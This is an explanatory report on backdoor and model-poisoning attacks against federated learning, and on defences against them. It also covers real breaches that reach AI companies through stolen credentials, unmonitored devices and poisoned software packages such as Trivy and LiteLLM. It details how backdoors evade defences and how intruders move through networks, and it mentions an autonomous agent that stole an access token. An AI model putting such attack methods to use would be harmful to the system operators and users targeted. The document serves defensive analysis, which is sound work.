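All these defences require the server to examine each device's change, but those changes can reveal private data. Many designs therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the changes. In a common version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts. If the true changes are 0.2 and −0.1 and the secret number is 7.3, the server receives 7.5 and −7.4. Neither number reveals a device's true change on its own, but they add up to the correct total of 0.1.

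Under secure aggregation, the server can't read individual changes, so it can't trim extreme values or measure the distances between changes. Krum also conflicts with secure aggregation because it would make one participant's model the shared model, visible to everybody. A size limit is difficult to enforce too, since honest devices can shrink their changes before hiding them, but a compromised device will skip that step. In principle, each device could attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden change is small enough. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues called secure and efficient checks of hidden changes a difficult open problem, and *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still describes malicious changes as extremely hard to detect under secure aggregation.

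It also prevents the operator from removing a compromised device's contributions afterwards. The city could remove a compromised sensor's readings because they were stored under that sensor's name. An operator who finds a backdoor in a federated model can't tell which device planted it, and may have to go back to an older copy of the model.

### How many compromised devices is realistic?

Most of this research assumes the attacker controls a large share of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, think much of it is therefore irrelevant to working systems. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar's team puts the realistic ceiling at 0.1% of devices for attackers who only tamper with data and 0.01% for those who break into the device and control its training.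 These figures are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions with specialists, not counts.

The team tested attacks at these levels on handwriting, small photographs and shopping records. It simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 devices, with 25 to 50 in each round. All the attacks were untargeted, meaning they were designed to lower overall accuracy. With a size limit, a trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Even with 1% of devices compromised, the drop stayed below one point in most tests. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending poisoned changes, accuracy fell by less than 5% with the size limit and did not fall with the other two rules. Since the size limit needs far less computation than the other two, the team sees little need for anything more elaborate.

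Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is harder to accept. For the handwriting task, the paper's introduction gives an accuracy loss of ten percentage points from model poisoning with 0.01% of devices compromised, while its results section gives about two. The scoring is also generous, because they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any time during training. They acknowledge that under plain averaging, one compromised device can ruin the model by sending an enormous change, but a model that was good before that round would still get a good score.

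The two teams also studied partly different things. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, which leave general accuracy almost untouched. The eight participants in 80,000 who planted backdoors in the Reddit experiment were 0.01% of the total, exactly the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic for attackers of this kind. Population size alone therefore doesn't explain why the results differ. The main reason is the limit on the size of updates, and according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the applications then in use relied on plain averaging, which has no such limit.

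### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm that a size limit stops the original attack, but show that a persistent attacker can get around it. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many attacks and defences under the same conditions. The table shows how often small photographs with the trigger fooled the finished classifier.

| Server's rule | Model replacement in one round | Repeated attack, fixed trigger | Repeated attack, optimised trigger |
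|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Size limit | 0.0% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 100% |

In the repeated attacks, compromised devices sent modest changes whenever the server picked them, over 300 rounds. A trimmed mean did not remove these changes because they were too similar to ordinary ones. Krum failed against the one-round attack because the compromised devices' enlarged changes were closer to one another than the honest changes were.

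The column of 100% figures for an attack named IBA overstates the threat. The attacker designs the trigger to resemble natural features of the target class. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began, so part of the attack's success does not depend on federated learning. They also found programming errors in the published code of earlier work, and one competing attack became much weaker after they corrected its code.

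More important for the dispute, the attacker held 10 of the 100 devices and the server picked 10 per round, so about two rounds in three included a compromised device. If the attacker held 0.01% of a large population, one round in a thousand would include a compromised device, and honest devices would have hundreds of rounds in between to gradually remove the backdoor.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an even stronger attacker, who knows the server's rule and sees every honest change before sending a poisoned one. With one to four compromised devices out of 20, this attacker broke 13 existing defences. The paper attributes these failures to how far the attacker's change deviates from honest ones. Outlier checks and robust averages catch large deviations but miss small ones. Briefly retraining the finished model on clean data removes weakly planted backdoors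 but not strong ones. An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can therefore choose a deviation which that defence misses.

Combining both kinds closed the gap, and the three best combinations withstood every attack in the study. They need some clean data at the server (2,000 images in the main experiments, or 4% of the total). Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or data from volunteers. Dao and colleagues reject the assumption that the server can have clean data, since the purpose of federated learning is to keep data away from the server. Collecting a few thousand sentences from volunteers seems a small burden for a keyboard company, but hospitals may find it harder to share even that much data.

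Studies that simulate larger populations still assume that a large share of devices are malicious. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 devices with 100 in each round, which is closer to a phone network, but makes 20% of them malicious, so a typical round contains 20 attackers. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests malicious shares from 20% to 40%, and reports that at 30% one earlier defence let the backdoor succeed 90% of the time. Results like these help identify when a defence fails, but they show very little about how it would perform across a billion phones if one in ten thousand were compromised.

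### One office computer among 247

Smaller systems don't have the protection of a huge number of devices. In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, a study published by the security company WithSecure, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) poisoned a shared intrusion-detection model from one of 247 computers.

Each computer counted how often one program started another over 24 hours. The server added up the counts and sent the totals back to all the computers. The model gives a high anomaly category to a rare pair of common programs, such as a word processor that opens a command window, because such a pair is often a sign of a break-in. The attacker wanted one of these pairs to look normal on all 247 computers.

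The direct method was to report the pair of programs more often than it had occurred. The researchers calculated how many false reports the attack should need. Sending that many succeeded in about half of the cases, and sending 20% more succeeded in all of them. If one of the two programs was less common, a few hundred or a few thousand false reports were enough. By comparison, an average computer honestly reported about 91,000 program starts.

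In a less obvious method, the attacker shifted the model's thresholds by reporting many other rare pairs, without changing the target pair's own count. About 9,000 false reports lowered one pair from category 50 to 30, and about 345,000 lowered another from 40 to 10. A third method, reporting negative counts, also often worked, but a server can stop it by rejecting those counts.

Outlier checks were useless because the honest computers differed so much. One honest computer reported 5.6 million program starts, a quarter of the total. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that each computer send proportions instead of counts, so that all have equal influence. This limits each computer's effect on the result, as a size limit does for changes to a model's weights. They also suggest comparing each computer's report with its own earlier ones. In their test, this revealed large injections but often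 missed those of a few hundred reports, and it wouldn't help if the attacker had controlled the computer from the start.

This model adds up counts and has no neural network, so the numbers don't apply to a phone keyboard. Every computer took part in every update, and a single computer made up 0.4% of the population, 40 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for attackers who control a device's training.

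### The price of enough devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical phone for such an attack costs about $25. The table applies that price to the Reddit experiment's population and to Gboard's.

| Share of devices | Among 80,000 | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8 phones, $200 | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 80 phones, $2,000 | 1 million phones, $25 million |
| 5% | 4,000 phones, $100,000 | 50 million phones, $1.25 billion |
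| 25% | 20,000 phones, $500,000 | 250 million phones, $6.25 billion |

The first row could be enough for an attacker who uses model replacement against a plain average, and for a small app it costs very little. The 5% row corresponds to the 50 participants in 1,000 that the attack needed against a size limit with noise. A company that wants to harm a competitor could afford this for a small app, but almost no one could afford it for Gboard.

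Besides buying the phones, the attacker must unlock them, avoid the checks that phone makers and app stores run, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with those skills and that much access could make money more easily by stealing logins or committing bank fraud. Fake devices would be far cheaper than real ones, but the team assumes that a well-run service would detect them.

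An attacker could also hijack other people's phones, either by renting access to phones that criminals already control or by compromising a popular app or a piece of software that many apps include. One success might give the attacker a million phones at once, so a cost estimate based on buying them one by one would be far too high. Someone who can tamper with the federated app itself may also be able to control the server, and would then not need the phones.

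When organisations train a model together, all of them usually take part in every round, so one compromised hospital in a group of twenty makes up 5% of the participants. This is the smallest share with which the attack by Fenaux and colleagues broke a defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups, because the members are bound by contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. They describe large data breaches as short-lived events in which intruders steal information but don't change the systems. The danger to a shared hospital model therefore depends on how easily an attacker can enter one member's network and how long the attacker can stay there.

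## Stolen logins and unmonitored devices as ways into a company's network

An intruder may get into the network of a hospital or an AI company by logging in as an employee. Criminals collect logins with infostealers, malware that copies the credentials saved on a computer, and sell what they collect. Office devices such as cameras and printers rarely run security software, so an intruder who controls one can work from it unnoticed.

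### How one infected computer opens other accounts

An infostealer infection often starts when someone runs malware disguised as another program, such as a video game cheat. The infostealer copies the passwords, session cookies, form entries and browsing history stored in the browser, and sometimes files where developers keep keys to cloud services. It can copy all of this and send it to its operator within a few minutes, and may then delete itself.

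The operator sells the stolen data or searches it for people with valuable employers. The browsing history shows which services a person uses, and the saved logins give access to them. If an infostealer infected the laptop of one of the city's engineers, a buyer might get the logins for the cloud storage, the build pipeline and the office chat in one purchase. Even after the malware is removed, the stolen credentials work until the engineer cancels them all.

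The infected computer may be an employee's own home computer, which the employer's security team usually can't monitor. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The intruders exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch for it had come out. They recorded what the employee typed and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material.

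### Why a second factor doesn't stop a stolen cookie or token

A second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, protects the login. After an engineer enters her password and the code, the cloud service sends her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser returns with every later request. The service normally accepts the cookie as proof that she has already logged in, so she doesn't need a new code for every page. A thief who copies the cookie into another browser can skip the login and continue her session.

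An access token can leak without anyone touching an employee's computer. Suppose an employee lets a scheduling assistant read her calendar. When she clicks "Allow", the calendar service gives the assistant a token, which the assistant's maker stores on its own servers. Anyone who breaks into those servers can use the token to read her calendar. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, adds that such tokens keep working after a password change and often give access to mail and files as well. Companies rarely review them after the first approval.

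| Stolen credential | Does a second factor stop the thief? | How to end the thief's access |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Usually | Change the password |
| Session cookie | No, the login has already happened | End the session |
| Access token | No, the user has already approved the app | Withdraw the app's permission |
| Key to a cloud service | No, programs use it without a person present | Replace the key |

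The first row includes "usually" because some fake login pages pass a victim's code on to the real service while it is still valid. RAND mentions a criminal service of this general kind that cost $400 a month. Hardware security keys resist such pages, but they too protect only the login, not the cookie the browser receives afterwards.

### The route from Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In April 2026 Vercel, a cloud platform on which other companies run websites and applications, disclosed that an intruder had read some of its customers' stored settings. The intruder got in through Context.ai, a small company that makes AI tools for office work. The two companies' bulletins together explain most of the route.

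How the intruder first got into Context.ai is the least certain part. According to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), in February 2026 an infostealer called Lumma infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The malware took logins for Google Workspace (Google's mail, calendar and file service for companies) and for several services that developers use.

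Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about such infections, calls this the "likely" origin, mainly because its database contains no other infostealer infection at Context.ai. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but the database can't include infections Hudson Rock never learned about. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, although Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention an infected computer. Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention one either, so the claim still depends on Hudson Rock.

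Hudson Rock also points out that the employee had visited administrative pages on Vercel's website. Their addresses suggest that these pages held the settings of a project in Context.ai's own Vercel account, so the visits are weak evidence of a second, direct way into Vercel's internal systems.

The next step is better documented. Context.ai states in its *Security Update* (2026) that in March it detected and stopped an intruder in its Amazon Web Services cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. It did not learn until April, after hearing from Vercel and investigating further, that the intruder had probably also taken access tokens.

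The tokens belonged to users of AI Office Suite, a consumer product that Context.ai had launched in June 2025. Its AI agents could build documents and presentations and, with the user's permission, act in the user's other applications. Shutting down the cloud environment couldn't disable the stolen tokens, because the services that accepted them ran outside it.

Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to *Security Update*, Vercel's own configuration appears to have let an employee give an outside app this much access to the company's Google Workspace. CyberScoop, a trade publication, observed that each company put at least some of the blame on the other. Both have a point, since Context.ai lost the tokens, but the one from Vercel would have been much less useful to an attacker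 if Vercel had restricted what its employees could approve.

According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not explained exactly how the intruder moved from the Google account to the internal systems. Trend Micro suggests the intruder may have used a shared sign-in, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool.

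Once inside Vercel's systems, the intruder read environment variables, which are settings that customers store for their programs to use while running, such as a database's address and password. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that no one could read it back later, but this option was off by default. The intruder listed and decrypted variables that customers had not marked. Encryption didn't protect them because the intruder was working through Vercel's systems, which could decrypt them.

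The intruder may not have set out to reach Vercel, even though the route there took many steps. Vercel reports that the compromise of the Context.ai app may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. An attacker with that many places to start needs only one that leads somewhere valuable. The intruder could have collected all the tokens first and chosen a target afterwards.

### What the intruder reached

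Vercel first found that the intruder had compromised the unmarked variables of a limited group of customers, and later identified a small number of additional accounts. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) also lists employee information and internal logs among the compromised data. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies checked the software packages that Vercel publishes and found no tampering. Tampered packages could have spread the attack to many developers who were not Vercel customers.

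Someone claiming to belong to the criminal group ShinyHunters offered to sell a larger set of stolen data, including source code and about 580 employee records. Known members of the group denied involvement, according to Trend Micro, and nobody has independently verified the claim.

Neither company has reported the theft of a model or training data. Vercel says the incident closed on 16 October 2026. The stolen settings could still have given the thief access to AI systems, because customers of such platforms commonly store database passwords and keys to AI services in them. A key to a hosted language model lets a thief use the model at the customer's expense but not copy its weights. A database password could do more harm if the database holds training data.

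One customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed its breach, OpenAI warned him about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. Trend Micro does not treat this single report as proof that Vercel already knew. But it suggests that customers should replace a key as soon as they get such a warning, even if the platform has not confirmed a breach.

### The webcam in the Akira case

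The intruder in the Vercel case needed no device inside the company. In a ransomware attack by the criminal group Akira, a webcam was decisive, but only at the end. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them. The security consultancy S-RM, which handled the incident, describes the attack in S-RM's *Camera off* (2025):

1. The intruders entered the network through a remote access system that was reachable from the internet.
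2. They installed a legitimate remote management program to keep their access, and copied data out.
3. They moved to a Windows server and tried to place their ransomware there.
4. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches a computer for suspicious activity, identified the file and quarantined it.
5. The intruders had already scanned the network and found webcams and a fingerprint scanner. They took over a webcam, ran a Linux version of the ransomware on it and encrypted files across the network.

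The webcam suited the attackers because it had serious flaws, ran a small version of Linux and had no EDR. S-RM doubts it had enough storage for any EDR tool. The camera reached the server through an ordinary file-sharing protocol, so the ransomware didn't have to run on the protected server. Traffic from the camera might have alerted the security team, but nobody was monitoring it.

In the camera route into the air-quality system, the attacker starts at an office camera and moves on to a laptop. The Akira group, by contrast, was already inside the network and had stolen data before it touched the webcam. The case is good evidence that attackers can use an unmonitored device to get around protection on other machines, but not of how easily an outsider can enter through one. An attacker could use the same method to disable an AI system by encrypting its training data on a shared drive. A device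 that can overwrite files could in principle also be used to alter them, although Akira wanted money and had no reason to do so.

### Phones, printers and air conditioning

An older case more closely resembles the camera route. In 2019 Microsoft reported that a hacking group it linked to Russia had used an office phone, a printer and a video decoder to get into company networks. The devices still had their factory passwords or lacked a security update. Once inside, the intruders looked for other vulnerable machines and for accounts with more privileges. Microsoft stopped the attacks early and couldn't tell what the group was after.

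Stolen logins also played a part in the well-known breach of security cameras made by the company Verkada. In some cases, the intruders reached the internal networks of Verkada's customers. RAND traces the breach to a badly configured server that exposed credentials for Verkada's internal systems. The intruders therefore didn't have to break into each camera separately.

RAND gives two versions of the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target. In the better-known one, the attackers got into the network through the heating and cooling system. In the other, they first compromised the company that supplied the system, then used that company's access to Target's network. The second version is more specific. If it is right, the attackers misused a supplier's access, much as in the Vercel case, and better security on the heating and cooling system itself wouldn't have stopped them.

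### Controllers beneath the operating system

The servers that train and run AI models contain a less visible device of this kind, the baseboard management controller. It is a small computer on a server's main circuit board, with its own processor, software and network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, change its firmware or install an operating system remotely, even when the server is switched off.

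These powers make the controller valuable to an attacker. Security software on the server runs in the operating system, above the controller, and usually can't inspect it. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious code from the controller.

Several server makers use MegaRAC, controller software from AMI. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, that lets an attacker who can reach the controller bypass its login. The affected products included a server built for AI training. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Later that year the security company Binarly described flaws in Supermicro's controllers that could let an attacker with administrator access install altered firmware. The Supermicro flaws are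 harder to exploit at first, but they can help an intruder stay for a long time.

The easiest thing an attacker can do with this access is disable the server, by using the controller to switch it off or damage its firmware. Stealing model weights takes more work. The attacker might start the server from a different operating system and read its disks, but encryption would prevent this if the key is stored elsewhere. Restarting the server would also interrupt training, which operators would probably notice. Companies usually protect controllers by putting them all on a separate management network that employees' laptops can't reach, and by installing firmware updates promptly.

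### What RAND concluded about stealing weights

RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal an AI company's model weights, but its study did not cover data poisoning. One of the 38 is to attack through the services and equipment the company uses, including printers, wiring, USB devices, chat software and the code embedded in chips. According to RAND, national security experts say that low-tech infrastructure such as heating and cooling systems is "rife" with vulnerabilities.

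The specialists largely agreed about how feasible it is to steal and misuse credentials, but they disagreed much more about supply chain attacks, the category that includes office equipment. The study therefore more strongly supports concern about stolen logins than about printers, although it recommends protecting both. Most of RAND's real examples come from outside the AI industry.

Its recommendations come in five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. At the second level, a company stores weights only on servers, separates its guest network from its work network, and can see and track every device on its networks. At the third, it monitors and secures its full supply chain, including "the air conditioners", and staff use the weights only through software that makes them difficult to copy. At the fourth, hardware limits how fast data can leave the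 place where the weights are stored.

That last measure works because the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. A hijacked device sending 10 megabits per second would need more than nine days to send one terabyte, while a server with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need a little over two hours. An office camera is therefore poorly suited to sending weights out of a building and would be more useful for finding the login of someone who can copy them over a faster connection.

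RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some are small enough to leak through a brief look at a screen. The study lists 44 ways to steal them. A hijacked camera facing a whiteboard, or a hijacked conference phone, could be enough on its own to steal an idea.

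Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that participants rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill. Careless conversation can reveal an idea without any hacking. The study's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, dividing information, people and systems so that fewer people and machines hold all the information. This also limits what an infostealer can find on one researcher's laptop. The study adds dividing up the network to its other measures at the third of its five levels.

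### Is there a public case involving an office device?

No publicly known case links an office or building device to stolen model weights or training data. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta and the French company Mistral. In both, people with legitimate access apparently shared copies. Attackers have also compromised two employee devices at OpenAI and Mercor, a supplier of training data, but office equipment was not the reported way in.

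The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A company that doesn't monitor its cameras may also not notice when they are used in a theft, as the victim in the Akira case didn't notice the traffic from its webcam. But stolen logins give intruders an easier route, so many would have no reason to use a camera.

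### Which defences would have helped

The Vercel and Akira cases call for almost entirely different defences.

| Defence | Vercel case | Akira case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Little effect, because the known steps ran through cloud accounts | Could have kept the webcam away from the file server |
| Limits on outside apps | Could have blocked the "Allow All" permission | No effect |
| Short-lived tokens | Could have helped if the intruder had no way to renew them | No effect |
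| Inventory | A list of connected apps could have revealed Context.ai | A device audit could have revealed the vulnerable webcam |

The market research company Forrester argues in *The Akira IoT Device Attacks Aren't Just About THAT Device* that network separation works only if something enforces the boundaries. Many companies divide their equipment into virtual networks but still let traffic pass between them. A camera should be able to contact the server that records its video and very little else. An intruder who hijacks the camera could then attack the recording server, but not the engineers' laptops or the training data. Forrester acknowledges that many companies avoid setting such limits because it is a lot of work. Someone has to determine what access each device legitimately needs, and a mistake can stop the device from functioning.

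S-RM also recommends monitoring the traffic of such devices, changing their default passwords, updating them and switching them off when nobody needs them. Monitoring is probably the most useful of these measures for a device with flaws that its maker hasn't fixed. Someone watching the traffic can easily recognise that a webcam suddenly exchanging large numbers of files with a server is abnormal.

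Limits on outside apps address the step that both bulletins in the Vercel case identify. An administrator can require approval before an app gets access to company mail or files, or allow only narrow permissions, such as reading a calendar. Trend Micro recommends treating each connected app as a supplier, with a review before approval and regular checks afterwards. Permissions are harder to restrict for AI agents than for older tools, because an agent that answers mail, edits documents and books meetings needs access to all three and becomes less useful without it. Employees who can't get approval may instead forward company documents to a private account, where the employer has no control over them.

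Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. A token that lasts 90 days and leaks at a random moment has 45 days left on average, while one that lasts an hour has 30 minutes. But an app that works in the background usually holds a longer-lasting credential that it uses to get new tokens, and an intruder who steals both can keep getting new tokens too. Malware that stays on an employee's laptop can likewise copy a fresh cookie each time the old one expires.

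A stronger method ties the cookie or token to a secret key inside a particular machine. The service then requires fresh proof that the key is present, so a copied token fails on any other computer. This protects well against someone who buys stolen cookies, but less well against an intruder who still controls the original machine.

Cancelling credentials early might have helped just as much. Hudson Rock had the stolen Context.ai logins for more than a month before the Vercel disclosure and claims that revoking them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. That is true only if the attacker got in through the February infection, and Hudson Rock has a commercial interest in making the claim. Context.ai could also have cancelled all its users' tokens in March as a precaution. This would have cut off any tokens the intruder had not yet used, though Trend Micro's timeline also puts the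 takeover of the Vercel employee's Google account in March.

The other measures depend on an inventory, although an inventory doesn't block anything by itself. A company can't put a forgotten printer on the right network or withdraw the permissions of an app that nobody remembers approving. The inventory has to include apps and cloud accounts as well as physical devices, because even a complete list of the machines in Vercel's offices would not have included Context.ai.

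### What the EU requires of device makers

Buyers can't repair a device whose maker provides no updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) therefore places duties on manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network, with exceptions for some products covered by other EU laws.

From 11 September 2026, they must report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

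From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the Act's security requirements. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must give it secure default settings. They must also keep a record of its software components and provide security updates for at least five years, unless they expect people to use the product for a shorter time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

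These rules would address several weaknesses of the webcam in the Akira attack, and they also apply to servers and their management controllers. But they don't ensure that owners install updates or stop employees from approving too many permissions. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, while the security requirements generally apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after December 2027. An office could therefore use cameras it bought in 2025 for a decade without the Act requiring their maker to fix any flaws.

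## Software packages that carry an attack into AI companies

An attacker can also hide credential-stealing code in the software that engineers install. In 2026 criminals did this with packages that many AI developers use, and in May their malware reached two employee devices at OpenAI. Installing such packages is a normal part of an engineer's job, so advice to avoid suspicious links and pirated games doesn't help.

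### From a public registry to a laptop and a build pipeline

Python developers get most of their packages from a registry called the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript developers get theirs from npm. When an engineer installs a package that draws maps, for example, the installer also downloads the packages it depends on, and the ones those depend on in turn, so she may end up with fifty packages after choosing one. Unless someone has fixed the versions in advance, the installer usually takes the newest version of each.

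The build pipeline does the same each time it assembles the city's software, perhaps dozens of times a day. A malicious release can therefore enter the pipeline minutes after it is published, without anyone at the city deciding to install it.

On a laptop, malicious code in a package can copy the keys to code repositories and cloud accounts. In a build pipeline, the environment variables may include the credential for publishing new versions of the company's own software, and this credential lets the attack repeat:

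1. A malicious version of package A runs on the computer of someone who maintains package B.
2. It copies the credential for publishing B.
3. The attacker publishes a malicious version of B.
4. B's users install it, and the attacker searches their credentials for a way into package C.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this cycle and contrasts it with the more common kind of malware, a new package that imitates the name of a popular one. Developers have to mistype a name or follow bad advice to install an impostor, but new versions of packages they already use arrive automatically.

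An attacker needs to steal only one new publishing credential to continue the cycle. If one download in 10,000 took place on a machine that could publish another popular package, 100,000 downloads would give the attacker ten more packages to infect. That rate is invented, and the number of packages could be lower because automated systems often download the same package many times.

### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

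Trivy is a free program that searches software for known security flaws. Companies often run it inside their build pipelines, where it can access the pipelines' credentials. According to *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, the attack on Trivy began in late February, when an autonomous software agent called hackerbot-claw exploited an unsafe setting in Trivy's code repository and stole an access token. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so the intruder may have been able to see the new ones.

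On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also moved dozens of existing version labels to malicious code, so a pipeline that fetched an older, supposedly safe version by its label could get the malicious code too.

Five days later the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. The first ran its malicious code when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM. The second, released 13 minutes later, ran its code whenever Python started on the machine. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* of March 2026, the malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because tools for building AI agents install it as a dependency.

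In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three features of their build pipeline. All its steps ran in a shared environment, its publishing credentials were long-lived and stored in environment variables, and it installed whichever version of Trivy was newest. They believe a malicious version of Trivy read the credentials during a security scan.

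Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* supports part of this account. The scanning job could access more than 230 secrets, far more than a scanner needs. But in every log that Boost Security sampled from 19 to 24 March, the job had installed a clean version of Trivy. The investigators think the malicious version more likely ran on a developer's computer, or in a job that got Trivy from another source. Trivy is still the likely origin, though nobody has publicly confirmed where the malicious version ran.

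A mistake in the malware helped expose the attackers. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again and started another copy, until one developer's machine ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM.

Someone also posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Boost Security found that a LiteLLM maintainer's account, which the attackers controlled, closed the warning 61 minutes later. Other accounts then buried it under meaningless thank-you messages, which made up 293 of its 334 comments. Most of these accounts were years old and seemed to belong to real developers, whose logins the attackers had probably stolen.

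### How long the March packages were available and whom they exposed

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. PyPI says they were there for 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them, and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The longer time is probably right, since PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. It also fits the download count better. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM, counting all versions, about 1,700 times a minute. That is only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, well below the reported downloads. In 152 minutes it is about 258,000, so a little under half of the installations took the newest version automatically.

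The difference matters because a company that checks its logs for only the first 40 minutes could miss an infection. LiteLLM advised checking everything up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

Estimates of the number of exposed organisations agree more closely but are easy to misread. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, and that CloudSEK, another intelligence company, counted close to 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar, which examined 2,188 of the records in detail, also gives a total of more than 2,500.

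Of those 2,188 organisations, 95% appeared in the data before 24 March, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM did not exist before that date. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy. At most 103 of the organisations could therefore have been exposed through LiteLLM alone, and headlines about a LiteLLM breach at 2,500 companies mostly describe the Trivy attack. The archive may be incomplete, so the total number of LiteLLM victims could be higher than 103.

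The total is not a count of confirmed break-ins either. SOCRadar rates 56% of its matches as high confidence, but even these show only that a stolen file came from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used the credentials in it. In one case, though, the EU institutions' cyber security service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and copy about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The LiteLLM attack also exposed Mercor, the supplier of training data.

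Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through npm packages and tools from the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM and then, on 27 March, to another Python package, Telnyx. PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically after reports from trusted researchers, but only 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, because nobody reported the package for the first hour and three quarters.

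### Two employee devices at OpenAI

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware, called Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages. A LiteLLM *Security Update* on the same wave of attacks warned about a malicious version of the Python package that the AI company Mistral publishes for its customers. LiteLLM was not affected this time because its software contacts Mistral's service without using that package.

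The malware also ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories that these two employees could open and took "limited credential material", but no other information or code. OpenAI cut off the affected devices and accounts, ended the users' sessions and replaced all the credentials in those repositories.

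The repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. A thief could use them to try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates but replaced them as a precaution, and Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June.

Cancelling the old Mac certificate immediately would have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. OpenAI instead worked with other companies to block new notarisation under the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's check of Mac software, and macOS by default refuses to open a newly downloaded app without it. A fake app would have run only if a user deliberately overrode that block. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it left some risk for a month.

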